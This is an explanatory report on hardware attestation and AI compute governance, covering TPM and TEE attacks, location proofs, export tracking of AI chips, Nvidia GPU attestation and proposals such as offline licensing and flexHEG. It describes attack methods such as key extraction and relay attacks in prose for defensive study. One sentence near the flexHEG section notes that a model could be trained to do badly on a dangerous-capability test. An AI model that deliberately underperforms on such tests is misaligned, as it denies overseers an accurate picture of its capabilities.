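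TPM-FAIL, published in November 2019 by Daniel Moghimi and colleagues, describes an attack that needs no laboratory. In two kinds of TPM, Intel's firmware TPM and a certified chip from STMicroelectronics, the time taken to produce a signature varied slightly with a secret number used in it. By timing many signatures, the researchers could compute the private key. They recovered a key from Intel's TPM in 4 to 20 minutes with access to the machine, and a VPN server's key in about five hours over a fast network. Both makers issued fixes, but owners also had to replace any exposed AK.

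Moving the TPM into the processor removes the wires that the earlier attacks exploited, and Kursawe and colleagues had suggested something similar in 2005. *faulTPM* (2023), by Hans Niklas Jacob, Christian Werling and colleagues, showed that a firmware TPM inside AMD's Zen 2 and Zen 3 processors can still be attacked. The researchers disturbed the power supply until the part of the processor that runs the TPM misbehaved, then extracted the secret that protects the TPM's stored data. The attack required inexpensive equipment and two to three hours with the machine.

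It also weakened the PIN, because an attacker who has the TPM's internal data can make unlimited guesses. If he could make 1,000 guesses a second, he would try every six-digit PIN in about 17 minutes. A long passphrase would still protect the disk, provided the encryption depends on the passphrase itself and not only on the TPM's check of it.

The damage to attestation from an extracted key depends on how the verifier recognises machines. An attacker who extracts an AK can forge quotes for one computer. Extracting an EK is worse, because the attacker can pass credential activation with AKs made in software and enrol machines that don't exist. A verifier that keeps a list of EKs will see that these machines all claim the same TPM, but one that accepts anonymous credentials may not notice.

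Extracting keys from many TPMs is slow. At three hours per server, an owner with 10,000 vulnerable servers would need 30,000 hours, or about 15 working years, for the whole fleet. Hiding only 500 of them would take 1,500 hours, or about nine months' work for one technician.

### The attacks compared

| Attack | Assumption that fails | Access needed | Effect on sealing | Effect on attestation | Remedy |
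|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the wires | Nobody sees what the TPM sends | Open case, minutes to hours; the PIN if there is one | Exposes the secret | None directly | PIN, encrypted sessions, integrated TPM |
| Moving the TPM | The TPM is still in its own computer | Removal of the chip | Releases the secret | False quotes | PIN or host secret for sealing; processor identity for attestation |
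| Separate reset | TPM and computer restart together | Open case, or faulty sleep handling | Releases the secret | False quotes | Reset marker, measurements kept in the processor |
| Relay (cuckoo) | The TPM that signs is in the machine being checked | Control of one machine's software, plus a healthy machine | None | A healthy machine answers for a bad one | List of EKs, platform certificates |
| Interposer | Measurements arrive unchanged | Device in the case, or control of a chip on the route | Releases the secret | False quotes | Authenticated sessions that the verifier can check |
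| Opening the chip | The chip resists a laboratory | The chip, specialist equipment, months | Exposes everything | Unlimited false quotes for that TPM | Revocation, if anyone finds out |
| Timing (TPM-FAIL) | Signing time reveals nothing | Software on the machine, or a fast network | Little, since it recovers signing keys | Unlimited false quotes for that key | Firmware update, new AK |
| Power faults (faulTPM) | The processor protects the TPM's data | Two to three hours with the machine | Exposes everything, weakens the PIN | Unlimited false quotes for that TPM | Unaffected hardware, long passphrase for the disk |

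For an agency worried about stolen laptops, the first row matters most, and a PIN deals with much of it. When the adversary owns the machine, the first row hardly matters, because he can already read his own disk, but all the other rows do. Kursawe and colleagues describe this case, noting that in shared computing or copy protection, the owner has an interest in lying about his machine.

The owner also controls several of the remedies. Dell's business computers can detect that somebody has opened the case and change the PCRs so that the TPM withholds the disk key. This is a good defence against a thief, but an owner can switch the feature off or replace the sensor. He also knows the PIN, can postpone firmware updates, and has months to work on the machine rather than the minutes a thief has.

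A distrustful verifier can rely only on its own checks and on protections the chip makers built in. It can keep its own list of EKs, demand platform certificates, and refuse TPM firmware with known flaws. These measures are available now and make the relay, the easiest attack for the owner, much harder. They do not stop an owner who resets the TPM or alters its traffic, and the Trusted Computing Group's defence against both was still a draft.

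## Proving where a machine is

An ordinary boot record contains nothing about where the machine is. To prove location, someone has to enter it by hand, vouch for the building, or work out the machine's distance from how quickly it replies. Governments want such proof for cloud servers that hold their data and for AI chips they have allowed companies to export.

### NIST's location tags

Cloud providers move virtual machines between servers, which may be in different countries. An agency whose data must by law stay in the United States needs to prevent moves to servers abroad. NIST circulated a proposed solution in 2012 and published the final version in December 2015 as Internal Report 7904, *Trusted Geolocation in the Cloud*. In it, Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues (2015) argue that the usual ways of locating a server were not secure and relied on management procedures that a cloud could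 not automate. NIST built its solution with Intel and several security companies.

The design has three stages:

- *Stage 0* checks that each server started with approved firmware and an approved hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. It repeats the check while the server runs.
- *Stage 1* lets a virtual machine move only between servers that pass these checks.
- *Stage 2* adds the server's location to the conditions.

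A server's location is checked last because a compromised server could report any location. Bartock, Scarfone and Feldman write in *Implementing Trusted Geolocation Services in the Cloud* (2016) that without the server's integrity, there is no assurance that its reported location is correct.

The location tag gets into the evidence as follows:

1. An administrator creates a tag, for example "USA, Maryland", and stores it in the part of the server's TPM that keeps its contents without power. The tag also includes a means of assigning it to that particular server.
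2. Whenever the hypervisor starts, Intel's dynamic root of trust measures it, and the server extends the stored tag into the TPM as well.
3. The server sends a quote to a verifier, which NIST calls the Trust Authority. The quote covers the tag along with the firmware and the virtualisation software.
4. If the quote passes, the verifier returns an authorisation token.
5. The cloud's management software moves the virtual machine only if the destination also satisfies the policy. The verifier keeps checking both servers, for example every five minutes.

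NIST tried this on two clusters of three servers each. On the first, a rule let virtual machines move only between trusted servers whose tags listed the same country, state and classification, and an administrator who tried any other move got an error message. The second used OpenStack, open-source cloud software, and only two of its servers qualified as trusted. The creator of a virtual machine could require a trusted start, a trusted start in a permitted location, or neither. If no other server met the requirement, the virtual machine stayed where it was.

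Suppose an administrator tags a server in Maryland, and someone later drives it to Mexico and plugs it in. The TPM still holds the Maryland tag and the software has not changed, so the server passes every check. The verifier compares the tag with the value recorded when the administrator set up the server, so it can detect an altered tag but not a moved server. The evidence therefore depends on the administrator's honesty and the physical security of the building. Tags are adequate for keeping a cooperative provider's automatic scheduling from sending a virtual machine abroad by mistake, but they are of little use if the provider wants to lie about location.

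NIST offered the system as a blueprint for others, and the project submitted its OpenStack changes to the official developers. NIST later used similar tags in guides on hybrid clouds and containers. The tests showed that the mechanism works on a few laboratory servers, but they did not show whether agencies adopted it.

### Measuring distance by timing

A verifier can limit how far away a machine is without relying on a tag, because no signal travels faster than light. It sends an unpredictable challenge and times the reply. If $t$ is the measured time, $p$ the least time the machine needs to compute its reply, and $v$ the speed of the signal, the distance $d$ satisfies

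$$d \le \frac{v\,(t-p)}{2}$$

Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways, so a machine that replies within 1 millisecond is at most 150 km away. Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of that speed, which reduces the limit to about 100 km. The 150 km limit holds for any connection, but the 100 km limit assumes that the owner has not built a radio link, since radio waves travel through air at almost the full speed of light.

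Delays in a machine's reply can only make it look farther away. Cables rarely run straight and routers hold up traffic, so a machine 30 km away may take 2 milliseconds to reply, which proves only that it is within 300 km. The verifier can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply. An owner cannot make a distant machine look near by delaying its replies, but anyone who can slow the network can make a machine that has not moved look as if it has left.

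Computing time causes a larger error. Suppose a chip takes 100 milliseconds to sign a reply, and the verifier subtracts 100 milliseconds from the measured time. If the owner finds a way to make the chip sign in 90, the 10 milliseconds saved would hide an extra 1,000 km of fibre. *Distance-bounding* protocols avoid this by leaving the signature out of the timed exchange:

1. The chip picks a random number and sends the verifier its hash, which commits the chip to the number without revealing it.
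2. The verifier starts its clock and sends a nonce.
3. The chip combines the two numbers by a trivial operation and returns the result at once. The verifier stops the clock.
4. The chip reveals its number and signs the whole exchange. The verifier checks the number against the hash and the result.

An accomplice near the verifier needs the chip's number to give the right result in time. If the owner's software can read that number in advance, it can send the number to the accomplice. The protected part of the chip therefore has to produce the fast reply itself.

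Timing also hampers relay attacks such as the cuckoo attack, because forwarding the challenge to a distant chip adds delay. The remaining attack is to extract the chip's signing key and put it in a computer near the verifier. Timing shows the location of whatever holds the key, so it would then show that computer's location instead of the chip's.

The response time only limits how far the chip can be from the verifier, so the verifier needs trusted servers in known places, called *landmarks*. Singapore is roughly 2,000 km from Hainan, China's southernmost province. If a chip answers a landmark in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 km away, which rules out Hainan and the Chinese mainland. Ten milliseconds is also plenty of time for ordinary network delays. If the landmark were 100 km from a border, the chip would have to answer within 0.67 milliseconds to prove it was on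 the same side, and few internet connections are that fast.

Several landmarks can narrow the area. If a chip is within 150 km of each of two landmarks that are 250 km apart, it must be in an area about 50 km wide and 170 km long. Each added landmark is another server the verifier has to protect, because an intruder who controls a landmark can report any timing.

### Proof of Cloud

A cloud customer may care more about who has physical access to a server than about its exact location. A *confidential virtual machine* runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), and its processor signs a report identifying the code inside. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) point out in *Proof of Cloud* that this report does not show which building the machine is in. Researchers have read secrets from such machines by attaching equipment costing under $1,000 to the memory connections, and Intel and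 AMD do not claim to protect against this. A company could therefore tell its customers that their data is in a major cloud while processing it on a server in its own office, where it could carry out the attack.

Rezabek and colleagues connect the processor's report to a TPM that the cloud provider has certified. In the stronger version of their design, the customer of the cloud rents a whole physical server:

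1. The dynamic root of trust measures the hypervisor and a virtual TPM into PCRs 17 and 18 of the server's physical TPM.
2. The virtual TPM creates an attestation key (AK) that works only while those PCRs hold the approved values.
3. The physical TPM signs a digest of that AK's public half. The cloud provider has issued the certificate for the physical TPM's endorsement key (EK).
4. The confidential virtual machine includes a hash of the AK's public half in its own report, which the processor signs.
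5. The verifier checks that the hash matches the key that signed the TPM evidence, that both reports are fresh, and that the certificates lead to the processor's maker and the cloud provider.

The verifier also compares the start-up measurements in the two reports, which should match if both describe the same virtual machine. Servers with identical software produce identical measurements, so the verifier needs the provider's certificate to identify a particular server.

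Rezabek and colleagues built a prototype on Google Cloud servers with Intel processors and found that it added little delay. They also prove formally that a hostile operator who controls all the server's software cannot pass off a machine elsewhere as one in the cloud. The proof assumes that nobody tampers with the hardware and that the provider issues certificates only for TPMs in its own data centres. Rezabek and colleagues also assume that keys are wiped from any server that leaves the protected site. If a provider sold an old server without wiping it, the buyer could produce evidence that it was still in the data centre.

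The weaker version covers ordinary rented virtual machines. The provider both runs the virtual TPM and issues the certificate, so the customer depends more on the provider's honesty.

As with NIST's tag, someone still has to vouch for the location, but now it is the provider. The argument for trusting the provider is that the damage to its reputation from tampering with its own servers would outweigh any gain. This is convincing for a large cloud company with many customers, but much less so for a small data centre that investigators suspect of diverting chips, or for a provider whose own government asks it to cheat.

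### Tracking exported AI chips

The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the export rules assume officials can detect when chips are diverted after a sale but give them no way to do so.

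In May 2025, eight members of the House of Representatives from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The bill has since become less specific about the method:

| | Bill of May 2025 | Committee version of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline after enactment | 180 days | One year |
| Requirement | Chips fitted with mechanisms that verify location | A mechanism that reliably shows whether chips have been illegally diverted, as far as practicable |
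| Accepted methods | Techniques that are feasible and appropriate | Software, firmware, hardware or physical measures, including periodic audits on site |

The 2025 wording comes from TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), a blog post whose writer says they have no legal experience, quotes the March text. The House committee approved its version 42 to 0, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025).

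By July 2026 the bill was expected to be part of the Senate's annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* cites unnamed sources who said that the bill had changed little and that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include it in the final defence package. Congress had not yet passed the package, but it has passed one every year for half a century. The measure would have the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported chips, so the law could take effect without any chip proving its location electronically.

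Nvidia, the largest maker of these chips, acted before the vote. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the company said on 30 November that it would require some overseas AI cloud providers to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for verifying which chips they have and where those chips are. The results would support Commerce Department audits, and Nvidia would also check sites after delivery. It said the software already covered more than 100,000 data centre chips.

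The value of such software as evidence depends on how it determines the location. If it passes on what the operator's computers report, it is like NIST's tag. If the chip itself signs a reply and a landmark times it, the operator has to defeat the chip. Here is how a smuggler might get around each kind of evidence:

| Evidence | How a smuggler could get around it | What makes that harder |
|---|---|---|
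| Location tag or company's written statement | Move the chips and leave the record unchanged | Inspections |
| Timed, signed reply | Extract the key and answer from near the landmark | Tamper-resistant chips, prompt revocation of keys |
| Data centre operator's certificate | Own or bribe the operator | Accepting only operators with much to lose |
| Audit on site | Bring the chips back for an announced visit | Surprise visits, having each chip sign a challenge |

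Rehman's main criticism of the March text is that the audits only have to be "periodic", so a company might know when to expect them. If the Commerce Department chose audits as the mechanism, it could randomize the dates in its own rules.

### The arguments over tracking

The industry's technical objection has weakened. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, later said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could implement the requirements. Foster has a stake in the bill, and he said Nvidia put nothing in writing. But Dorsey, another supporter of the bill, writes in *The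 AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026) that developers have already demonstrated timing-based verification on Nvidia's H100 chips. Nvidia's decision to require tracking software also suggests that some form of tracking is practical. However, a demonstration with a willing owner does not show that the method would work against a smuggler.

Supporters argue that tracking would allow more exports. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says that without it officials must choose between broad restrictions, which push buyers towards Chinese chips, and approvals that lead to mass diversion. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, add that honest owners could cheaply show that they still have their chips. They warn that the hardware might have to resist attackers as capable as a state. Ansari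 sets a more modest standard, borrowed from nuclear inspections, that tampering need only leave evidence.

Nvidia has also objected to "backdoors", "kill switches" and "spyware" in its chips. The Action Fund replies that the bill forbids them, but the clause it quotes only prevents the bill from being construed as requiring mechanisms that could hinder a chip, such as a kill switch, and does not ban them. Nvidia's worry has some basis, because O'Gara and colleagues themselves suggest that reliable location reports could help officials deactivate chips in forbidden countries. Nvidia is also concerned about the cost of compliance, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

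Tracking could still be useful if smugglers disconnect the chips. Suppose 100,000 exported chips must each reply once a day, smugglers have taken 500, and 1 percent of the others are offline on any given day. About 1,500 chips will not reply on the first day, and inspectors cannot tell which of those were smuggled. After a month, nearly all the chips that were not smuggled will have replied at least once, so inspectors can look for the roughly 500 that have not. This works only for chips sold with the requirement in place, because whoever holds the chips already smuggled has no reason to connect them.

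Location checks cannot detect when Chinese companies rent chips in other countries, because those chips are where their owners say they are. In November 2026 the Commerce Department said it would restrict shipments to countries including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. One reason was that Chinese companies have used rented computing power there to train AI models.

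## Attesting AI accelerators

Evidence about what software an AI chip is running has to come from the chip itself and the computer around it. Most data-centre AI chips, also called accelerators, are graphics processing units (GPUs), which have their own firmware, memory and small security processors. In 2023 Nvidia began shipping a GPU, the H100, that can sign a report on its own state. The signed report is part of *confidential computing*, which lets customers run AI models on rented servers without the operator reading their data. Governance proposals would use the same technology to show outsiders what a chip's owner is doing with it.

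### How an Nvidia GPU attests

Nvidia publishes little about the internals. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced them together by intercepting traffic between an H100 and its driver and comparing it with Nvidia's patents. The process runs roughly as follows:

1. During manufacture, the chip receives a *device identity key*, burned permanently into fuses. Only the GPU's security hardware can use it.
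2. When the GPU starts, code in permanent memory checks the signature on the first firmware before running it. That firmware checks the next piece. Some boards have a separate root-of-trust chip that also checks the first firmware.
3. The GPU combines its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive an attestation key (AK). The device identity key signs a certificate for the AK.
4. The verifier sends a nonce. The GPU returns the nonce and its evidence in a report signed with the AK, as *EnclaveX* (2026) describes. The evidence has 64 records, each with the hash of a measured component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration.
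5. The verifier checks a chain of five certificates that ends at Nvidia's root. It uses its own copy of the root, in case the driver supplied a false one, and asks an Nvidia service whether any certificate has been revoked.
6. The verifier reads the driver and firmware versions in the report, downloads Nvidia's signed reference values for those versions and compares them with the records.

Nvidia's design also requires a confidential virtual machine on the server's main processor, protected by a TEE from Intel or AMD. The verifier is usually a program inside that virtual machine. The virtual machine and the GPU agree on session keys and encrypt the data they exchange, because the server's owner could probe the connection.

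A remote relying party needs two reports. The processor's report identifies the software that started in the virtual machine, including the program that checked the GPU. The GPU's report covers the GPU's firmware and settings but does not identify the AI model or the training program.

### The GPU and the TPM compared

| Step | PC with a TPM | Nvidia GPU in confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent identity | Endorsement key, normally unable to sign | Device identity key, able to sign |
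| Key that signs reports | The owner creates and enrols it | The GPU derives and certifies it |
| First measurement | Main processor's firmware, sent to the TPM over a bus | Security hardware inside the GPU |
| Record | PCRs, with an unsigned event log | 64 records inside the signed report |
| Reference values | Mostly from the owner's clean machine | Published by Nvidia for each version |
| Revocation | TPM makers' certificates and the owner's own list | Nvidia's online service |
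| Software that the user runs | Optional measurements by the operating system | Only through the processor's report |

The device identity key can sign the AK's certificate directly, so the GPU's owner doesn't need the credential activation exchange that TPM enrolment requires. The measurements stay inside the GPU and don't cross a bus where an interposer could change them. The verifier doesn't have to replay a log because the signed report contains the individual hashes.

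The largest practical difference is in the reference values. Nvidia says it generates them when it builds each driver and each version of the GPU's main firmware, as NSA wanted PC makers to do with every product revision. This is easier for Nvidia because it controls the chip, the firmware and the driver, while a PC combines parts from many suppliers. According to an IETF wiki page, the service also offers values for Nvidia's network cards and switches, and these values can use CoRIM, the IETF's general format.

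Because the verifier looks up the values for the version given in the report, an old release with a known flaw would also match unless the verifier sets a minimum version. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists both version numbers among the contents of a verifier's result, so a relying party can enforce a minimum version itself.

Anyone who checks an Nvidia GPU depends on Nvidia. Nvidia announced that users of its attestation services would need an account and an access key from 15 August 2025. Its privacy notice says that it collects users' IP addresses and the identities of their GPUs. Intel offers a verifier that runs locally, but says it still needs Nvidia's reference values and certificate status. A government that relied on Nvidia's services would reveal to Nvidia which chips it was checking, and could lose access if Nvidia closed its account. It could keep copies of the reference values, because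 they are signed, but old copies of the revocation data would not include newly revoked keys.

### What the newest chips support

Confidential computing on the H100 did not at first work for large models. Gu and colleagues had a server with eight H100s, but their setup let them assign only one to a confidential virtual machine.

Its successor, Blackwell, removed that limit. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran eight Blackwell B200 GPUs in confidential mode with encrypted links between them. With well-configured software, confidential mode reduced throughput by about 1 to 3 percent when running a finished model, although some standard configurations lost 30 to 40 percent. Training on eight GPUs was 10 to 13 percent lower in throughput, entirely because the traffic between them was encrypted. At that rate, a 90-day training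 run would take 10 to 13 days longer.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field. They tested one server and did not audit its security. The largest training runs use thousands of servers, and the benchmark leaves out traffic between servers, so the overhead for those runs is unknown.

Nvidia's next platform, Vera Rubin, extends protection to a whole rack, which Nvidia calls the first rack-scale TEE. Nvidia says the rack, the NVL72, is in full production. It has 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, so a verifier must establish that all 108 chips and the switches between them are genuine and belong to the same rack. In a June conference talk, two Nvidia engineers, Nertney and Gilson (2026), listed proving that the components belong to the same rack as an open problem. Without that proof, an operator could substitute a component or relay a report from elsewhere. The engineers also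 found inconsistent implementations and gaps in the standards for attestation policy.

The same talk covered *out-of-band* attestation, which collects evidence over a separate management channel instead of through the computer's operating system. This could suit inspectors because they would not need to run a program inside the owner's virtual machine.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, tracking software that the company now requires some overseas cloud providers to use, already uses attestation outside confidential computing. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), it supports the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but offers cryptographic attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. It therefore gives weaker evidence about the Hopper-generation H100s already in service.

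### Attacks on the processors beside the GPUs

Server TEEs encrypt memory so that someone tapping the wires between the processor and memory learns nothing useful. In 2025, several teams showed that this protection can fail. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) summarises an attack that used second-hand equipment costing under $1,000. An earlier estimate for this kind of equipment was about $170,000. SecurityWeek notes that two similar attacks from 2025, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only against older DDR4 memory. TEE.fail worked against DDR5, which the latest Intel and AMD servers use.

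The attack exploits a weakness in the encryption, which always turns the same data at the same memory address into the same encrypted text. Suppose "yes" always becomes 71 and "no" always becomes 38. An observer who has once worked out which is which can read every later answer without the key.

The researchers extracted a key used to authenticate an Intel server's attestation reports, even though Intel rated the server fully up to date. They could then sign reports for software that had no protection. They also extracted a signing key from a program inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's latest server processors.

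This also broke GPU attestation, although the researchers did not extract a key from any GPU. They passed Nvidia's checks by presenting a genuine report from a GPU in another computer as their own, while running work outside any TEE. This is the cuckoo attack with a GPU in place of the TPM. A verifier can trust the GPU's report only as far as it can trust the processor's evidence that the right virtual machine requested it.

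Intel and AMD consider such attacks out of scope, and SC Media reported that neither planned to issue a fix. Intel has also said that a microcode update cannot fix the memory encryption in existing processors. Sakurai (2026) writes in *TEE Anchor* that an older Intel design for consumer PCs resisted this class of attack, but that Intel discontinued it, partly because of its performance. Sakurai does not consider it realistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

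The vendors' position is defensible for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company, because the bank mainly needs protection against software attacks and careless staff. It does not suit an inspector who suspects the operator.

Most responses try to show that the machine is held by a trustworthy party. In Sakurai's design, the organisation that manages a server signs a certificate for its processor's unique identifier, and the verifier checks that the identifier in the processor's report matches. This adds about 5 milliseconds to the check, whereas a quote from a physical TPM takes about 550 milliseconds in Rezabek and colleagues' Proof of Cloud design. Intel has a similar scheme for its processors, and AMD can give a registered cloud provider a signing key specific to that provider.

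Like Proof of Cloud, all of these rely on whoever manages the server, so a dishonest owner could certify their own machines and attack them in private. An inspectorate could adapt Sakurai's scheme by listing the processors, sealing the servers and then issuing the certificates itself. It could revoke a certificate as soon as someone broke a seal. The evidence would then depend on physical inspection as much as on cryptography.

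### What governance proposals would add

A developer might promise not to train any model with more than $10^{25}$ operations, the threshold above which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Existing attestation could help verify part of this promise. The developer and an inspector could agree on a virtual machine containing the training program and a counter. The processor's report would show that this virtual machine had started, the GPUs' reports would show that the GPUs were genuine, and the counter would sign a total at the end. O'Gara and colleagues describe the goal as reporting a workload's size or duration without revealing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. They also suggest that auditors could evaluate a model this way without receiving a copy.

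Training code changes often, so approving each version would bring back the problem of reference values. The inspector could instead approve only a small program that does the counting. But that program has to monitor the GPUs' work, and a dishonest owner could try to bypass it. The program also can't count work on chips outside the agreed virtual machines, so the inspector needs another way to find undeclared computing.

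Ansari rates 20 governance mechanisms on a four-point scale, from currently deployable to speculative. Counting operations on the chip receives the third grade, "requires R&D", which means that it is plausible but has no working prototype. He describes three designs:

| Design | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Counters already in the chip | Cheapest, since the H100 already counts its operations | Their purpose is debugging, and firmware can reach them |
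| Thousands of small security blocks spread over the chip | An attacker has to defeat many blocks | Each block is physically exposed |
| One separate processor in a protective enclosure | Easier to protect physically | A single point of failure, with an unknown effect on speed |

Ansari suggests starting with the existing counters where providers cooperate, and using enclosed processors where the stakes are higher. This seems sensible, but success with cooperative providers would show little about how the system performs against a state that wants to cheat.

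O'Gara and colleagues also propose verifying *cluster configuration*, the number of accelerators connected by fast links. Training a large model requires many chips that constantly exchange data, so a limit on cluster size could restrict large training runs without affecting smaller workloads. Encrypted links could support such a limit if each chip communicated only with chips in its authorised group. Blackwell chips already encrypt these links to protect customers' data, but the owner decides which chips to connect.

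### Offline licensing

Under offline licensing, a chip would compute only while it holds a valid licence. With the security blocks that Ansari describes, it could work like this:

1. The maker puts the licensor's public key into the chip's permanent memory.
2. The chip generates a random number, which its owner sends to the licensor.
3. The licensor signs a licence that contains the random number and an allowance of computing.
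4. The chip checks the signature and adds the allowance. Each authorised computation reduces it, and the chip stops when nothing is left.

The random number prevents the owner from using a licence twice or on several chips. The chip needs no internet connection, since someone could carry the licence to the data centre on a memory stick.

The circuits would be small. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need fewer than 400 million, or less than 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100.

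The size of the allowance determines what the licence can control. A chip running at a full speed of $10^{15}$ operations a second would use about $2.6 \times 10^{21}$ operations in 30 days, so reaching $10^{25}$ in that time would take roughly 3,860 such chips. A licensor who received 3,860 requests from one company would have reason to ask questions. But the licence limits only the number of operations, so the licensor would need other evidence to tell whether the company was training one model or answering customers' queries.

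The main political objection is that a licence is a kill switch. Whoever issues licences can stop a hospital's chips by refusing to renew their licences, and an intruder who steals the signing key can license every smuggled chip. Nvidia has avoided building a kill switch into its own tracking software, which can monitor GPUs but cannot disable them, according to Jacobs in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*.

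O'Gara and colleagues reserve licensing for cases where the risks warrant it or the buyer is less trusted. Like supporters of location tracking, they argue that monitoring chips could reduce the need for sales bans, but concede that relaxing export controls might require extremely high confidence. A licensor could reduce the danger of sudden shutdowns by issuing new licences well before the old ones expire, though this would also let a smuggler keep using a stolen chip for longer.

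### flexHEG

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose a more general device, flexHEG, in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. A tamper-proof enclosure would hold each AI chip, its memory and a *guarantee processor*. This processor would sit between the chip and the outside world, read all the data and instructions that pass through, and sign claims about them.

Putting the memory inside the enclosure matters because the TEE.fail attack relied on reaching the memory wires in an ordinary server. If somebody tried to open a flexHEG device, a separate detection system would erase the device's secrets, including the key that signs its claims. The buyer could also choose a version that destroys the AI chip. The detection system would have no remote trigger, so that nobody could use it as a kill switch.

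Guarantee processors in different devices could combine their records. A thousand of them could jointly certify that a training run had stayed under an agreed number of operations, without revealing the exact number. They could also enforce rules, for example by refusing to continue a training run until the model passes certain tests. The chip's owner, a government or a group of states could set the rules.

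Petrie and colleagues suggest that the device might have to install a firmware update every three months to keep the AI chip working. The updates would repair flaws, and a chip that smugglers kept offline would eventually stop working. But whoever signs the updates could change the rules, or disable chips by withholding an update. Requiring several states to approve each update would limit this power. If three of five must agree, no single state can alter the rules, but any three can block an update, which might stop the chips for everybody. The update interval would be adjustable, and a longer one would leave more time to resolve a deadlock but also let smugglers use offline chips for longer.

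Petrie and colleagues are confident that some variant is technically feasible, but expect that early versions may have to compromise on security and on the rules they support. They want the enclosure to resist determined states, so it would face the kind of laboratory work that opened Infineon's chip in 2010. Ansari asks only that tampering leave evidence, which is more achievable if inspectors visit. Even a perfect enclosure would not solve the problem of testing models. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that developers could train a model to do badly on a dangerous-capability test, and that detecting this without exposing the developer's secrets is very difficult.

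The long schedule is another serious problem. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that another 4 years would pass before enough of the new chips were in use. If development began in January 2027, wide coverage would arrive between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Ansari argues that the plan may no longer be workable by then, because it depends on a few companies dominating chip production.

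### Who holds the keys

Every mechanism above depends on a key that someone has to guard. Sakurai writes that the makers of processor TEEs know either the attestation key or the secret from which the machine derives it. A maker could therefore forge a report, as could an intruder or government with access to its records. For GPUs, anyone who controlled Nvidia's certificate authority could forge a report by certifying a key made in software as belonging to a GPU that does not exist.

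How much American control of Nvidia's keys matters depends on who is checking whom. If the US government inspects chips abroad, that control is mostly an advantage. If China wanted to check an American data centre, it would have to believe that Washington had not ordered Nvidia to certify false devices. Either side could reject evidence that depends on one company keeping its keys secret, even without assuming that Nvidia is acting in bad faith.

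A chip could reduce this dependence by generating its own key and releasing only the public half. The certificate authority could also split its signing key so that several parties must cooperate to use it. A public log of device certificates, like Google's log of phone software, would reveal that some certificates belonged to nonexistent GPUs if it listed more certificates than chips made. Inspectors would need the production figure from someone other than Nvidia, perhaps the factory that makes the chips.

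Key custody is one problem, and another is that outsiders cannot examine most of the hardware and firmware. Gu and colleagues could not determine which of the GPU's internal processors produces the attestation report, because an Nvidia talk and Nvidia's patents differ on this point. With confidential mode on, the H100 hid nearly all its control registers from the server's owner, but 1,042 still returned values, and no public document explains them all. The researchers also found that some information about commands to the GPU travelled unencrypted, and reported their findings to Nvidia. If closed firmware matches its reference value, the verifier knows that Nvidia released it but has to trust Nvidia about what it contains.

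Open designs would remove much of the need to trust the vendor's published hashes. With open firmware, a verifier can read the code, compile it and calculate the reference value itself, provided that the same source always compiles to the same file. OpenTitan is an open-source design for a root-of-trust chip. Caliptra is an open-source block that chip makers can build into larger chips to measure their firmware and sign the results, and Nvidia helped start the project. Ansari reports that Petrie and colleagues recommend designs like these for the guarantee processor.

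An open design does not prove that a factory followed it. Inspectors could buy chips at random and examine them under a microscope, which usually destroys them. If a factory had altered 1 percent of its chips, a sample of 300 would include at least one altered chip about 95 percent of the time. If it had altered only 10 of 100,000, the chance would be about 3 percent. Sampling works well against a flaw in every product but poorly against a few altered chips meant for one data centre. Petrie and colleagues want every relevant party to be able to monitor the supply chain, and to guard against the targeted alteration, inspectors would have to watch the chips from the factory until they were installed.

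## Checking that an AI data centre has declared everything

The EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on AI developers to report their own computing. Ansari found that none of the three had an independent technical way to check the figures. A verifier who wanted to check a data centre would need to settle three things:

- *Accuracy*: whether the declared work happened as described.
- *Compliance*: whether the declared work obeys the rule.
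- *Completeness*: whether the owner left anything out.

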